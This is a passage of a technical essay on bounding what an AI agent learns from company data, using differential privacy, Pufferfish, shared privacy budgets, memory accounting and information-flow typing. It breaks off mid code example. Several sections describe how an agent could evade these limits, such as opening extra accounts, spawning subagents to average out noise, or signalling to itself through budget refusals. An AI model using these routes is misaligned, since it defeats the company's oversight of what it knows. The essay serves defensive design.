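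*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes may now raise his premiums. The insurer has learned something about him from the study, but it would have learned the same thing whether or not he took part, so differential privacy does not count this as a leak. Preventing it would also prevent researchers from learning that smoking causes cancer, which was the purpose of the study.

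The customer service agent could make the same kind of inference. Suppose it learns from noisy counts that customers who cancel their direct debit and then ask for a new billing date usually fall behind within three months. If it then reads an email in which Mrs Okafor does both, it has good reason to expect her to fall behind, even though the counts would have shown the same pattern without her record. It could make the same prediction about a customer who joined after it queried the database.

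Outside information can also turn a harmless statistic into an exact fact about a person. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the example of someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person learns Gross's height as soon as a database gives the average, even if Gross is not in the database.

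Their general proof extends this to any private fact and any useful database. Useful answers must be ones the observer could not have predicted, so someone who knows the data can extract a random-looking string from those answers, use it to scramble the private fact, and give the scrambled version to the observer. The scrambled version reveals nothing on its own, but once the observer has the database's answers, it can rebuild the string and unscramble the fact. Adding noise does not prevent this if the answers stay reasonably close to the truth, because error-correcting methods can recover the same string from slightly different answers.

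Dwork and Naor concede that the observer in their proof is arguably contrived, since nobody normally sends out private facts scrambled in this way. But an agent that reads a company's email could quite often come across simpler cases like the one about height. If a customer writes "I owe £300 more than the average on my street", the agent can work out the customer's debt once it learns the average.

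### Records that rise and fall together

When people's records are related, as in the town with the closed factory, the ceilings on what the agent can come to believe may fail badly. Suppose Mrs Okafor lives in a building with 100 flats, and the landlord pays everyone's bills, so either all 100 accounts are in arrears or none are. The agent asks how many are in arrears, at ε = 0.1. The noise has a scale of 10, so an answer of 96 leaves practically no doubt that Mrs Okafor's account is in arrears. That answer is almost 10,000 times as likely if her account is in arrears as if it is not. If the records were unrelated, the ratio could be at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

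The database tool is working correctly, because the noise still hides a change to Mrs Okafor's row alone. But the agent knows about the landlord, so it never considers that only her row might be different.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, describe a similar example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in which one patient's medical record is perfectly correlated with those of many others. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "no free lunch" theorem of 2011 supports Kasiviswanathan and Smith's point that no useful mechanism can limit changes in belief under every possible pattern of data. A useful mechanism's answers must let the agent distinguish at least some databases, such as one with about 400 people in arrears from one with about 4,000. If Mrs Okafor were in arrears exactly when the total was about 4,000, those answers would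 reveal whether she is in arrears. Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about which patterns of data are plausible.

Researchers disagree about what this implies for differential privacy. According to *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025), its original guarantee is meaningful only when records are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) argues that the guarantee needs no such assumption when read as a limit on cause and effect. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the result through her own answer and through Byron's, so changing her genes could have up to twice the effect that ε allows. But changing only her answer has an effect of at most ε, however closely it is related to Byron's. On this reading, ε = 0 is the same as noninterference,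 the property that changing a secret input makes no difference to what an observer sees.

Tschantz and colleagues are right about what the definition guarantees, and their reading makes sense for Ada when she decides whether to take part. It is less reassuring for a company that wants to limit what an agent knows, because the agent ends up with the same belief about Ada whether the evidence came from her answer or Byron's.

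### Choosing what counts as one record

A company can deal with some of these relationships by protecting a larger unit, which requires deciding whether a database entry is a complaint, a customer, a household or a business client. If the privacy loss for one row is ε, the loss for a group of c rows is at most c × ε. Dwork and Naor consider this tolerable for small groups but expect the protection to disappear for large ones, because the database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

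Suppose the agent asks for the number of complaints in a region, and the tool treats each complaint as a separate row at ε = 0.1. As before, the tool counts at most 20 complaints from any customer. The choice of unit then has these effects:

| Protected unit | Rows it may contain | Its ε if each row has ε = 0.1 | Noise scale needed to keep its ε at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
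| One customer | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| A household with 4 accounts | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| A business with 50 accounts | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

A seemingly strict ε of 0.1 per complaint still allows an ε of 8 for a household, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to about 97%. Protecting the business properly would require enough noise to make a regional total of a few thousand complaints useless.

The unit can also be smaller than a person. *Summarizing table*, a catalogue of variant definitions, includes versions that protect a single attribute of a record, a person or a group. If the unit is an attribute, a customer's address, payment history and credit grade would each get their own ε, and an agent that asked about all three could learn much more about the customer than any one ε suggests.

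Even two companies that both protect whole customers may mean different things by ε. Some definitions compare databases before and after a record is changed, while others compare them before and after one is added or removed. Changing a record amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that a mechanism with loss ε under the add-or-remove definition can have a loss of up to 2ε when a record's value changes. At ε = 1, a 1% suspicion could then rise to 7% rather than 2.7%. An auditor therefore cannot interpret ε without knowing both the protected unit and which databases the definition compares.

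### Secrets that are not one row among many

Differential privacy works best when the agent is seeking information about a group and the company wants to protect the individuals in it. But much of the information that would give an agent power over a company is about a single thing, such as a planned merger, a manufacturing process or a flaw in the company's software.

Suppose the company plans to close its Leeds office, and 300 emails discuss the plan. The agent asks how many emails mention a closure in Leeds. If the unit is one email and ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10, and an answer of around 300 reveals the plan. The budget protects each email but not the secret they share. If the company treats all 300 emails as one unit, the noise needs a scale of 3,000, and the agent learns nothing useful from the count. No noise level in between would solve the problem, because any useful answer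 would reveal the plan.

Averaging over many cases can't cancel the noise when there is only one case. Suppose an agent asks whether the payment system has a flaw that lets outsiders log in as administrators. With randomised response at ε = 1, it gets the wrong answer 27% of the time. That is too unreliable for an agent fixing such flaws, but still a useful hint for one trying to exploit them. At ε = 5 the answer is right 99.3% of the time, which effectively reveals the secret.

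An agent meant to repair the flaw also needs to read the program exactly as it is, since a program with random changes may not run. For work like this, the company can decide whether to show the agent a file, but showing a noisy version wouldn't be useful.

### Protecting other secrets, and what it costs

Defenders of the general approach can reply that nothing forces a company to protect rows. Pufferfish privacy, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala developed, lets it choose other secrets. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out its three ingredients. The company lists the possible facts it may want to hide, picks the pairs of facts that an observer should be unable to tell apart, and specifies a set of probability distributions that represent what the observer might plausibly believe about the data. A mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for every pair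 of secrets s₁ and s₂, every distribution θ in the set and every output w,

P[M(X) = w | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X) = w | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. X is the data, which is now random as well, because the observer is uncertain about it.

*Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), an information-theoretic study of the framework, shows that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets are whole databases, each pair consists of neighbouring databases, and the set contains every distribution. Another special case, attribute privacy, protects a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of customers in arrears. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) applies Pufferfish to communications within organisations and argues that people who know the subject matter can define what needs protection without being privacy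 experts.

For the Leeds office, the pair would be "the company plans to close it" and "the company does not plan to close it". Suppose the agent believes that exactly 300 emails would mention a closure if the plan exists and exactly 20 if it doesn't. The noise then has to hide a difference of 280, so at ε = 1 it needs a scale of 280. A question whose answer has nothing to do with the plan, such as how many customers changed address last month, needs no noise to protect the plan. Answers therefore lose accuracy only when the question bears on a secret the company has listed. Keeping the plan hidden still makes the answer to the question about Leeds nearly useless.

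The company also has to list its secrets in advance. It could list the Leeds plan, but not a software flaw it hasn't yet discovered, which an agent reading the code may find first. The company must also guess what the agent might believe, which is difficult when the agent has read much of the internet and some of the company's email. The guarantee may not hold if the agent's real beliefs fall outside the set the company chose. If the company includes every possible belief, the "no free lunch" theorem applies again unless the company protects only something as narrow as a single row.

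Accounting also becomes harder, because Pufferfish losses do not always add up the way ordinary privacy losses do. Suppose the company has split an encryption key into two parts, each of which looks completely random by itself. An answer that reveals only one part gives the agent no information about the key, so its Pufferfish loss for the key is zero. A filter would add the two zeros and allow both answers, and the agent would have the key. A company therefore could not simply put Pufferfish losses into a standard privacy filter. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses how such guarantees combine.

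Saeidian and colleagues propose a different measure, pointwise maximal leakage, which grows at most in proportion to the number of answers. With a limit of ε on this leakage, an answer can raise the probability of any feature of the data by at most a factor of e^ε, even if nobody thought to list that feature. Calculating the leakage requires assumptions about how the data arose, but not about what each observer believes.

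This limit protects some company secrets much better than others. At ε = 1, the agent's chance of guessing a random six-digit access code can rise from one in a million to at most 2.7 in a million. But if the agent already thought the Leeds office had a 50% chance of closing, the limit would let it become certain, because 2.7 times 50% is more than 100%. Saeidian and colleagues intend this, since they consider an answer useful if it reveals features that were fairly easy to guess and private if it hides the harder ones.

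## Keeping one account across identities, sessions and memory

A privacy filter limits only the queries that go through it. Suppose the company gives the customer service agent a budget of ε = 1, and the agent opens nine more accounts with the database tool, each with its own budget of 1. The agent can then reach a total of ε = 10, enough to turn a 1% suspicion about Mrs Okafor into near certainty, even though all ten filters work correctly. The same can happen if the budget resets every month or if ten agents share what they learn. The company therefore has to decide who counts as one learner and how long each budget lasts. This problem arose in web browsers and advertising systems before it arose with agents.

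### Chrome's Privacy Budget

Websites can recognise a returning visitor without cookies by combining details of the browser, such as the screen size and the installed add-ons. Google proposed a Privacy Budget to limit this fingerprinting in Chrome. The browser would estimate how much identifying information each detail reveals and keep a running total for each site. Once a site reached its limit, further requests would return an error or a generic value.

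The natural unit for such a budget is the bit. A detail that is true of one visitor in eight reveals 3 bits, and about 33 bits are enough to identify one person among eight billion.

Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* argues that any estimate of the total would be misleading, because the same question reveals different amounts about different people. Learning that someone uses Firefox Nightly, a test version of Mozilla's browser, reveals more than learning that they use Chrome, because far fewer people use Nightly. If half of all visitors give one answer and one in 10,000 gives another, the question reveals 1 bit about each person in the first group and roughly 13 bits about each person in the second.

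Adding up the bits doesn't work either, because the details are related. A site that knows a screen's width learns little more from its height, so adding the two usually overstates the total. Adding can also understate the total, as when two features each appear in one visitor in four but only one in 1,000 has both. For a visitor with both, the sum is 4 bits and the real figure is about 10. The sum of privacy losses measured in ε, by contrast, is always a valid upper limit.

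Mozilla also expected the budget to break websites. A site that ran out could lose access to functions it needed. Which functions it lost would depend on the order of its requests, so a page might work for one visitor and fail for another. Worse, a site could use the budget itself to track visitors, by spending all of it on a chosen set of details and checking later which ones the browser still returned. If the budget covered any 10 of 20 details that each used the same amount, the site could mark visitors with 184,756 different patterns. An agent could leave itself messages in the same way if the database tool kept repeating old answers after refusing new ones.

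Chrome never adopted the limit. Mozilla preferred that browsers expose less information and block sites that abuse it. A budget for each site would also have faced the problem of the ten accounts, because a company can cheaply register new domain names and combine the data collected through them.

### LinkedIn's budget for each analyst

A business that knows its customers can assign accounts more reliably than a browser can. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that lets marketers ask, for example, which articles are most popular among chief executives in India. Without noise, a marketer could ask the same question about a slightly larger group and work out from the difference what one person had read. LinkedIn therefore adds noise to the answers and gives each marketer a privacy budget.

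Before running a query, the system estimates how much of the marketer's privacy budget the query will use and checks that enough is left. Afterwards it deducts the amount actually used, which for some queries depends on how many results came back. It keeps two such budgets, an information budget that corresponds roughly to ε and a call budget that corresponds to δ.

Marketers can move between data centres, and the centres' records of the remaining privacy budget take some time to synchronise. A person would rarely gain from the delay, but an agent that sent hundreds of queries to two centres at once might exceed its privacy budget before the records matched.

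LinkedIn assumes that marketers do not collude, which is reasonable for rival advertisers, who have little incentive to share their research. It also renews the budgets over time, on the grounds that the underlying data keep changing.

### Why separate budgets fail without collusion

Later work on online advertising showed that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. The Attribution API, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), would let advertisers measure whether their ads lead to sales without following individuals from site to site. The browser stores a private record of the ads a person sees. When the person buys something, the shop's site requests a report from the browser, which encrypts it. A separate service combines many reports and releases only noisy totals.

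Each browser originally enforced a separate privacy budget, ε, for each querier (usually an advertiser) in each period, such as a week. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the privacy loss to one querier can exceed ε. With n other queriers, it can reach ε + nε′, for some ε′ greater than zero.

One cause is that answers influence later data. A news site may show an ad for shoes or for hats depending on the advertisers' bids, and the bids depend on what each advertiser learned from earlier measurements. The record of ads shown therefore contains information from both advertisers' answers. In the customer service department, one agent might read a noisy count of arrears and recommend sending reminder letters to a region. When another agent later counts the letters, its answer also reflects what the first agent learned, but that information counted only against the first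 agent's budget.

Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates another leak. Suppose many agents each measure arrears in a town and ask a detailed follow-up only if the figure is high. The follow-ups use up the shared budget, so a newcomer whose query the tool refuses can infer that arrears are probably high. A lone agent learns nothing new from a refusal, but here the refusal also depends on answers the newcomer has not seen. At ε = 1, the proof applies with at least 18 other queriers.

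Both proofs construct worst cases, and typical leaks may be much smaller. But separate budgets would be sound only if no two queriers used overlapping data and any shared limit were too loose to ever block a query. Tholoniat and colleagues advise against trying to meet these conditions, because removing shared limits would weaken users' privacy.

### Shared budgets and deliberate exhaustion

A single account for all queriers closes both gaps because it adds up everything they learn, but it also lets any querier use up the budget for everyone. In tests by Tholoniat and colleagues, each querier could use ε = 1 per device per day, and the shared budget was 8. A dishonest site could therefore use up a visitor's shared budget in one visit by redirecting them through eight domains it owned. When that person later bought shoes from an honest shop, the browser would send the shop an empty report.

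Big Bird, the system that Tholoniat and colleagues built, relies on a pattern that honest measurements share, in which a person sees an ad on one site and later buys something on another. It sets a quota on how much of the shared budget can go on measurements involving any one site that shows ads, and another quota for any one shop. It also lets each deliberate action by the user, such as a click, bring in at most two or three new domains. If any relevant quota or budget is too low, the browser leaves the data for that period out of the report and deducts nothing for it. An attacker therefore needs many real actions by real users, which are much harder to get than domain names. Limiting the number of requests would be a poor defence because many requests use no privacy budget, and limiting budget use per hour would stop sudden attacks but not slow ones.

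The researchers tested this on advertising records from the company Criteo, covering 1.4 million devices. They added a simulated attacker with 25 fake domains and the visitors of ten busy sites.

| Design | Limits what all queriers learn together? | Median error, no attack | Median error, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | No | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Separate budgets and a plain shared budget | Yes | 5.2% | 48.5% |
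| Big Bird | Yes | 5.2% | 5.5% |

An attacker who knew the exact amount left in each quota on every device could raise Big Bird's error to 28.6%. Tholoniat and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because a real attacker would probably lack that knowledge. The error also depends on how the quotas are set. When the quota for ad-showing sites was 0.5 instead of 2, the error rose to 14.0% without any attack, and at 5 the ordinary attacker could push it to about 20%. The records came from a single advertising intermediary, so a real browser would probably face heavier demand. The draft standard has adopted Big Bird's method of managing budgets and now describes the weakness of separate budgets.

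A company has an advantage over a browser here, because it starts its own agents and can refuse to open an account for any other program. It would still need quotas, because an agent stuck in a loop or following planted instructions could use up the shared budget and leave the other agents unable to work. The nearest equivalent of Big Bird's limit on user actions would be a quota for each request from a human manager.

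### Adding noise once

A shared account correctly deducts from the privacy budget each time a question is repeated, but the company could also avoid these repeated deductions. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies a user's agent that holds medical measurements and sends noisy versions to an outside service, which is the learner. For the customer service company, the database tool would take the place of the user's agent, and the customer service agent would take the place of the outside service.

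If the user's agent adds fresh noise each time the service asks, the service can average out the noise. Asking for a derived value can reveal even more. Suppose the service asks for a measurement x between 1 and 100, and also for 1/x. The method divides each range into about 1,000 steps and scales the noise to the step size. The values 1 and 2 are about 10 steps apart, so at ε = 0.1 per step, any noisy answer for x is at most about e (2.7) times as likely under one value as under the other. But 1/1 and 1/2 are about 500 steps apart in the range for 1/x. At the same ε per step, that factor can reach about e⁵⁰, which lets the service tell the two values apart almost perfectly.

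The proposed system, RootGuard, adds noise to each original measurement once, stores the noisy values, and calculates every later answer from them. If the service repeats a query, it gets the same number, and if it requests 1/x, it gets one divided by the noisy x. By the post-processing theorem, further queries cannot increase the privacy loss.

Anshumaan and colleagues tested the system on eight medical formulas with data from a US health survey. One formula estimates the risk of liver scarring from a patient's age and three blood measurements. They simulated an attacker that knew the noise method and the population averages. With fresh noise for each query, the attacker's average error in reconstructing the measurements fell from 10.2% after one query to 3.2% after sixteen. With noise added only once, the error stayed at 13.2% however many queries the attacker made.

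RootGuard also gave more accurate medical results, with an average error of 7.8% compared with 20.3% for fresh noise, at ε = 0.1 per release and the same total budget. Results were similar in 21,600 sessions where a real language model, GPT-5.4 nano, handled the requests. But RootGuard achieves this accuracy by using the whole budget on the original measurements, which makes them less noisy than in the attack test, so a user cannot get the full accuracy gain and the full privacy gain together.

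The ε in this study also gives a weaker guarantee than the same ε in a database budget, because it applies to each step on the scale. At ε = 0.1, the probability of the same output can differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, between two values 100 steps apart. The noise hides the exact measurement but not whether it is high or low.

For the customer database, the same idea would mean using randomised response to add noise to every record once, then calculating all counts from the noisy copy. At ε = 1, this gives a standard error of about 960 customers for a count of the whole database, however many counts the agent makes. If the tool instead added separate noise of that size to each count, a budget of ε = 1 would allow about 680 counts if the privacy losses were simply added up, or about 16,000 with the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues and δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding noise once therefore suits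 an agent that will query the database for years, but not one that needs a few accurate counts.

The tool has to keep the noisy copy between sessions. If it made a new one every Monday, the agent could average the copies to remove much of the noise. When a customer's record changes, the company must either leave the copy out of date or use more of the privacy budget to make a new one.

### A budget for what memory passes on

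An agent's notes about a person can reveal a secret without stating it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. The app cannot ask whether the user has diabetes, but it can guess after enough suggestions that avoid sugar.

Their system puts a trusted program between the stored notes and the language model that writes the replies. For each request, this program reads the relevant notes and picks one instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give advice suitable for someone watching their blood sugar". The model receives the instruction and never sees the notes. The program gives each instruction a score u between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the notes, and picks it with probability proportional to

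e^(ε × u ÷ (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most the scores can change when the protected notes change.

Suppose there are only two instructions, one for blood sugar and one generic, and Δ = 1. The scores are 1 and 0 if the notes mention diabetes, and 0 and 1 if they don't. At ε = 0.67, which is close to the setting in the main tests, the program picks the blood-sugar instruction 58% of the time for a user with diabetes and 42% of the time for one without. A single choice therefore reveals little, but repeated choices reveal more.

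To limit the total, the program keeps a separate account for each sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or debt. If it reads a note that could be evidence of both, it charges both accounts. When a choice would take any account over its cap, the program gives the generic instruction instead. With a cap of 2 and a charge of about 0.67 per choice, each account allows three choices.

Kim and colleagues compared conversations based on pairs of synthetic memories that differed in only one attribute. After 16 requests, a classifier scored the conversation with the attribute higher 84% of the time when the model could read the notes, and 49%, about chance, when the model got only the instructions. A judge model scored the replies for expected personalization, giving them 0.51 with the instructions, 0.52 with the notes and 0.43 with generic instructions only. The noise also caused mistakes, such as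 dietary advice for users without the condition, but no more often than when the model read the notes directly.

The guarantee is weaker than this test result suggests. A cap of 2 still allows the odds to change by a factor of 7.4, so a 50% suspicion could rise to 88%. However, the guarantee covers the instructions as well as the replies, so it also limits what the model learns from the notes, although the design's purpose is to protect the user from the app.

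The accounts are accurate only if someone has correctly listed which notes are evidence of which attribute. When the researchers made the program record a note's privacy loss in only one of the several accounts it affected, that account showed 2.0 while the true loss was 4.0. When they removed the cap, the loss reached 5.33 after 16 requests. The proof also requires the program to choose which notes to read without looking at their contents. Agents that search their notes by meaning would need a further private step, and its privacy loss would have to be counted too.

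Memory is also only one of the places where an agent keeps what it has learned. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, work through the case of an agent that books appointments for someone who cannot attend in the evening. The agent has used this person's history to improve its own standing instructions, and it also consults its memory. Someone who sees the new instructions and the bookings can learn about the constraint from both. The total privacy loss is at most

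(K × ε₀ + ε_v + B, K × δ₀).

K is the number of times the agent consulted private records while drafting the instructions, including failed attempts, and each consultation added ε₀ and δ₀. Choosing the best draft added ε_v, and B is the memory cap for this attribute. If K = 20, ε₀ = 0.05, ε_v = 0.5 and B = 2, the total ε is 20 × 0.05 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the odds could change by a factor of up to 33. The memory account alone would show an ε of 2, which corresponds to a factor of up to 7.4. Each later release from private data adds its own ε and δ.

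This sum comes from analysis, not a working system, and it holds only if the agent's actions do not depend directly on the raw notes. An agent that must act reliably on a fact about one person cannot hide that fact from those who see its actions. For example, if the agent never requests an evening appointment for people with the constraint, differential privacy requires the chance of an evening request for people without it to be at most δ, which is close to zero. In the worked case, the agent stays within the limit by choosing between two daytime appointments for everyone.

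### Copies and subagents

The arithmetic of these systems also applies to copies of an agent, although nobody designed the systems for that case. LinkedIn could assume that rival marketers would not share answers, but copies of an agent may all work for the same manager and can pass on everything they have read with almost no effort.

Suppose an agent starts ten subagents, each with its own budget of ε = 1, and has them all ask how many people at Mrs Okafor's address are in arrears. The true answer is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. It could guess correctly about 70% of the time from one noisy answer, and about 87% of the time from the average of all ten. With fifty subagents, the average would let it guess correctly over 99% of the time.

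Agents that can exchange messages or read the same notes should therefore share one account. Their messages then use none of the budget, by the post-processing theorem, and the proof by Haney and colleagues covers subagents that work at the same time. The parent agent could instead divide its budget in advance and give each of ten subagents 0.1, but a subagent that finished early would leave some of its share unused.

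If each of the ten subagents handles a different region and every customer belongs to only one region, each subagent can use the full ε = 1 instead of a share of it, and no customer's total privacy loss exceeds 1. This limit can fail when records overlap. If Mrs Okafor, who moved to a small town in March, appears in the records of two regions, her total can reach 2. Lin and colleagues point out the same problem for an agent that drafts its instructions from one part of a person's history and tests them on another, because the same fact may appear in both.

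A new version of the model should not automatically get a new account either. If it can read the old notes, or if its developer trained it on transcripts of the old version's work, it starts with some of what the old version learned.

### Budgets that refresh

A system in constant use will eventually exhaust any fixed privacy budget, so designers look for ways to renew it. The Attribution API gives each period's data its own budget. A question about last week's ads draws on last week's budget even if an advertiser asks it a month later, and only new data bring a new budget. This is sounder than resetting the budget every month for the same records.

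If the company gave its agent a new budget of ε = 1 every month, the total for a customer whose record never changed could reach 12 after a year. If the agent made many small queries, the formula of Whitehouse and colleagues would put the limit at about 3.6, which still allows the odds to change by a factor of 37. An agent with stored notes can combine all the answers from the year, whereas a human analyst might have forgotten January's by December.

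Even a budget tied to new data gives limited protection to facts that stay the same. Someone with diabetes will probably buy similar food every week, so each week's data offer another chance to learn about the diagnosis. In the Big Bird tests, the shared budget was 8 per device per day. Over 30 days, one device's privacy losses could add up to 240, which is far too high to limit what all the queriers together could learn about a lasting habit.

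A company might want to renew the budget after deleting what the agent has learned. Lin and colleagues note that neither deletion nor renewed consent reduces past privacy loss, since other people and services may have copies. Thorough deletion can still reduce what the agent itself knows. In one benchmark they report, with 200 pairs of synthetic profiles, a deleted fact could be reconstructed from the agent's memory in 73.5% of cases when only the original note was removed. The rate fell to zero when the system also removed or rebuilt everything derived from the note, but this required a complete record of which notes came from which.

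## Labels, taint tracking and information flow types

Thorough deletion requires a record of which notes came from which. Information flow control can keep that record, because anything a program computes from labelled data inherits the label. Labels also suit some secrets that a privacy budget handles badly, such as a plan to close an office, which a company can label as easily as a table of a million customers. However, an ordinary label shows only where data came from or who may read it, not how much of the original information remains.

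### How labels combine

Most label systems follow the model that Denning (1976) set out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The model consists of a set of labels, a "may flow to" relation between them, and a rule for labelling data that a program computes from several inputs.

Suppose the customer service company labels each item with the set of people and programs that may read it. Data may flow from a source with readers R₁ to a destination with readers R₂ only if R₂ ⊆ R₁, meaning that everyone who can read the destination could already read the source. When a program combines two items, only those who could read both may read the result, so its label is the intersection of the two sets.

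| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Mrs Okafor's complaint | support staff, manager, agent |
| Her payment record | billing staff, manager, agent |
| A disciplinary note about the employee who took her call | manager |
| A summary of the complaint and the payment record | manager, agent |
| A summary of all three | manager |

The agent may summarize the complaint and the payment record, but it may not save the summary in a folder that support staff can open. It may not read the disciplinary note. These labels can express both kinds of limit. Leaving the agent out of a label's set of permitted readers limits what enters its context, and the other names in the set limit where the data may go afterwards.

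The combined label, called the join, is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. Denning derives these rules from what it means for information to flow. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it makes no sense to forbid copying *a* straight to *c*. If *a* and *b* may each flow to *c*, then so may anything computed from them, because a program could copy both to places with *c*'s label and combine them there. With a few more assumptions, such as a finite number of labels, the labels form a lattice, in which any two labels have a join.

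If an agent may read two items separately, the lattice also allows it to read anything computed from both. With fixed labels, the company could therefore have prevented the agent's inference about Mrs Okafor's arrears only by withholding either the email or the query result.

### Noninterference

To judge whether a system enforces its labels correctly, researchers need a definition of success that does not mention labels. The standard one is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a system as a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands from various users. Write wᵤ for what user *u* sees after the sequence, and p_G(w) for the same sequence without any commands from members of group G. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′,

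wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ.

Let G be the personnel department and G′ the agent alone. Suppose the department records an employee's dismissal, and the agent then asks for the staff directory. Noninterference requires the agent to get the same directory it would have gotten if the department had not recorded the dismissal. A system that removes dismissed employees from the directory therefore violates noninterference.

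For programs, researchers usually state the definition in terms of variables. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, labels each variable as high (secret) or low (public). Take any two starting memories, μ and ν, that agree on all the low variables, and let μ′ and ν′ be the memories after the program has run. The program satisfies noninterference if

μ and ν agree on low variables ⇒ μ′ and ν′ agree on low variables,

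provided that both runs finish. Someone who sees only the final low variables can then learn nothing about the initial high ones.

Both definitions compare two runs, so an auditor cannot check them from one log. Suppose a log shows that the database tool returned "no action needed" for Mrs Okafor. A tool that returns this for every customer would produce that log, and so would a tool that returns it only for customers who have paid. The agent learns nothing about her payments from the first tool, but learns from the second that she has paid. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) uses that name for requirements on whole sets of runs. It contrasts noninterference with rules such as "the system may not write to the network after reading a file", which an auditor can check one run at a time. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) applies the same point to requirements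 about knowledge, such as a company's limit on what its agent can learn.

A company's complete copy of the text that reached the agent shows what the agent read, but not which secrets influenced that text. To identify those secrets, an auditor also needs the code of the tool that produced the text, or a way to rerun the tool with one secret changed. If the tool is deterministic, one pair of runs with different results proves a violation, but matching results don't rule out violations in cases the auditor did not try.

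Noninterference does not rule out such inferences from permitted information either. Goguen and Meseguer call this the aggregation problem and say they do not address it.

### Checking a program before it runs

A program's text describes all its possible runs, so a checker that reads the text can establish noninterference without running the program. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, by Denning and Denning, showed how a compiler could do this. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, by Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), recast the method as a type system whose types are security labels, and proved that every program it accepts satisfies noninterference.

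The checker has to catch two kinds of flow. The statement `priority := in_arrears` is an explicit flow, because it copies the secret directly. The following program is an implicit flow:

```
if in_arrears = 1 then priority := 1 else priority := 0
```

Each assignment uses only a constant, yet `priority` ends up equal to `in_arrears`. To catch this, the checker keeps a label for the current branch, which is the join of the labels of all the conditions that decide whether the program reaches that point. It accepts an assignment x := e only if

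label(e) ⊔ label(branch) ⊑ label(x),

where ⊔ means join and ⊑ means "may flow to". Suppose `in_arrears` is high and `priority` is low because the agent will see it. The checker then proceeds as follows.

1. Before the if-statement, the branch label is low.
2. The condition reads `in_arrears`, so the label inside both branches is high.
3. The constant 1 is low, and the join of low and high is high.
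4. High may not flow to low, so the checker rejects the program.

If `priority` were high as well, the checker would accept the program, but the tool could not then show `priority` to the agent.

Volpano and colleagues express the rule by giving each command a type. A high command assigns only to high variables, and an if-statement with a high condition may contain only high commands. Their proof compares two runs that start with the same low values. As long as the conditions are low, both runs take the same branches and assign the same values to low variables. At a high condition the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can change a low variable, so the low variables still agree at the end.

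The checker also rejects some harmless programs. If both branches set `priority` to 0, the result reveals nothing, but the checker still rejects the program because it does not compare what the branches do.

Even for programs that pass, the theorem covers only the final values of variables. Smith gives the example of a loop that runs forever unless a secret is zero, so an agent waiting for the tool would learn something from a timeout. Running time can also reveal a secret through effects that the program's text doesn't show. Smith ran a program, adapted from one by Agat, that seems to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. It took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the processor stored recently used data.

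Noninterference needs a stricter definition for programs that involve randomness. In an example by McLean that Smith describes, one part of a program copies a secret number between 1 and 100 into a public variable, and another part puts a random number from the same range into that variable. A coin flip decides which part runs first. Every final value is possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a definition of noninterference that considers only which results are possible. But the variable ends up containing the secret with probability 101/200, and any other given number with probability 1/200. The ratio is 101, a privacy loss of about 4.6. Smith and others therefore developed type systems that require the probabilities of public results to stay the same when secrets change.

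### Tracking taint while a program runs

Taint tracking attaches labels to values while a program runs, so a company can often use it on existing code without adding labels to the program's text. The programming language Perl has a built-in version called taint mode. Each simple value carries a flag that marks it as tainted or untainted, according to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Perl documentation, one tainted value in an expression makes the whole result tainted. If the program tries to use a tainted value in a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, Perl stops with an error. Perl's labels mark untrusted data, but the same method can track secret data. TaintDroid, a tool for mobile phones, labels data such as the phone's location and detects when an app sends them to a third party.

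Checking a program before it runs has some advantages over tracking information as it runs. Denning points out that, with tracking, a program could leak a secret by deliberately attempting forbidden operations, if the program's owner can later read the list of refusals. An agent that sees a tool's error messages could learn from them in the same way. A prior check also doesn't slow the program down. But it can't detect flows that the program's text doesn't specify, such as those caused by a fault in the hardware or the programming language.

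A run-time tracker can record a branch label too, but it sees only the branch that the program takes. Denning describes a program by Fenton that exploits this. In the version below, `arrears` is true if Mrs Okafor is behind on her payments:

```
flag := false; out := false
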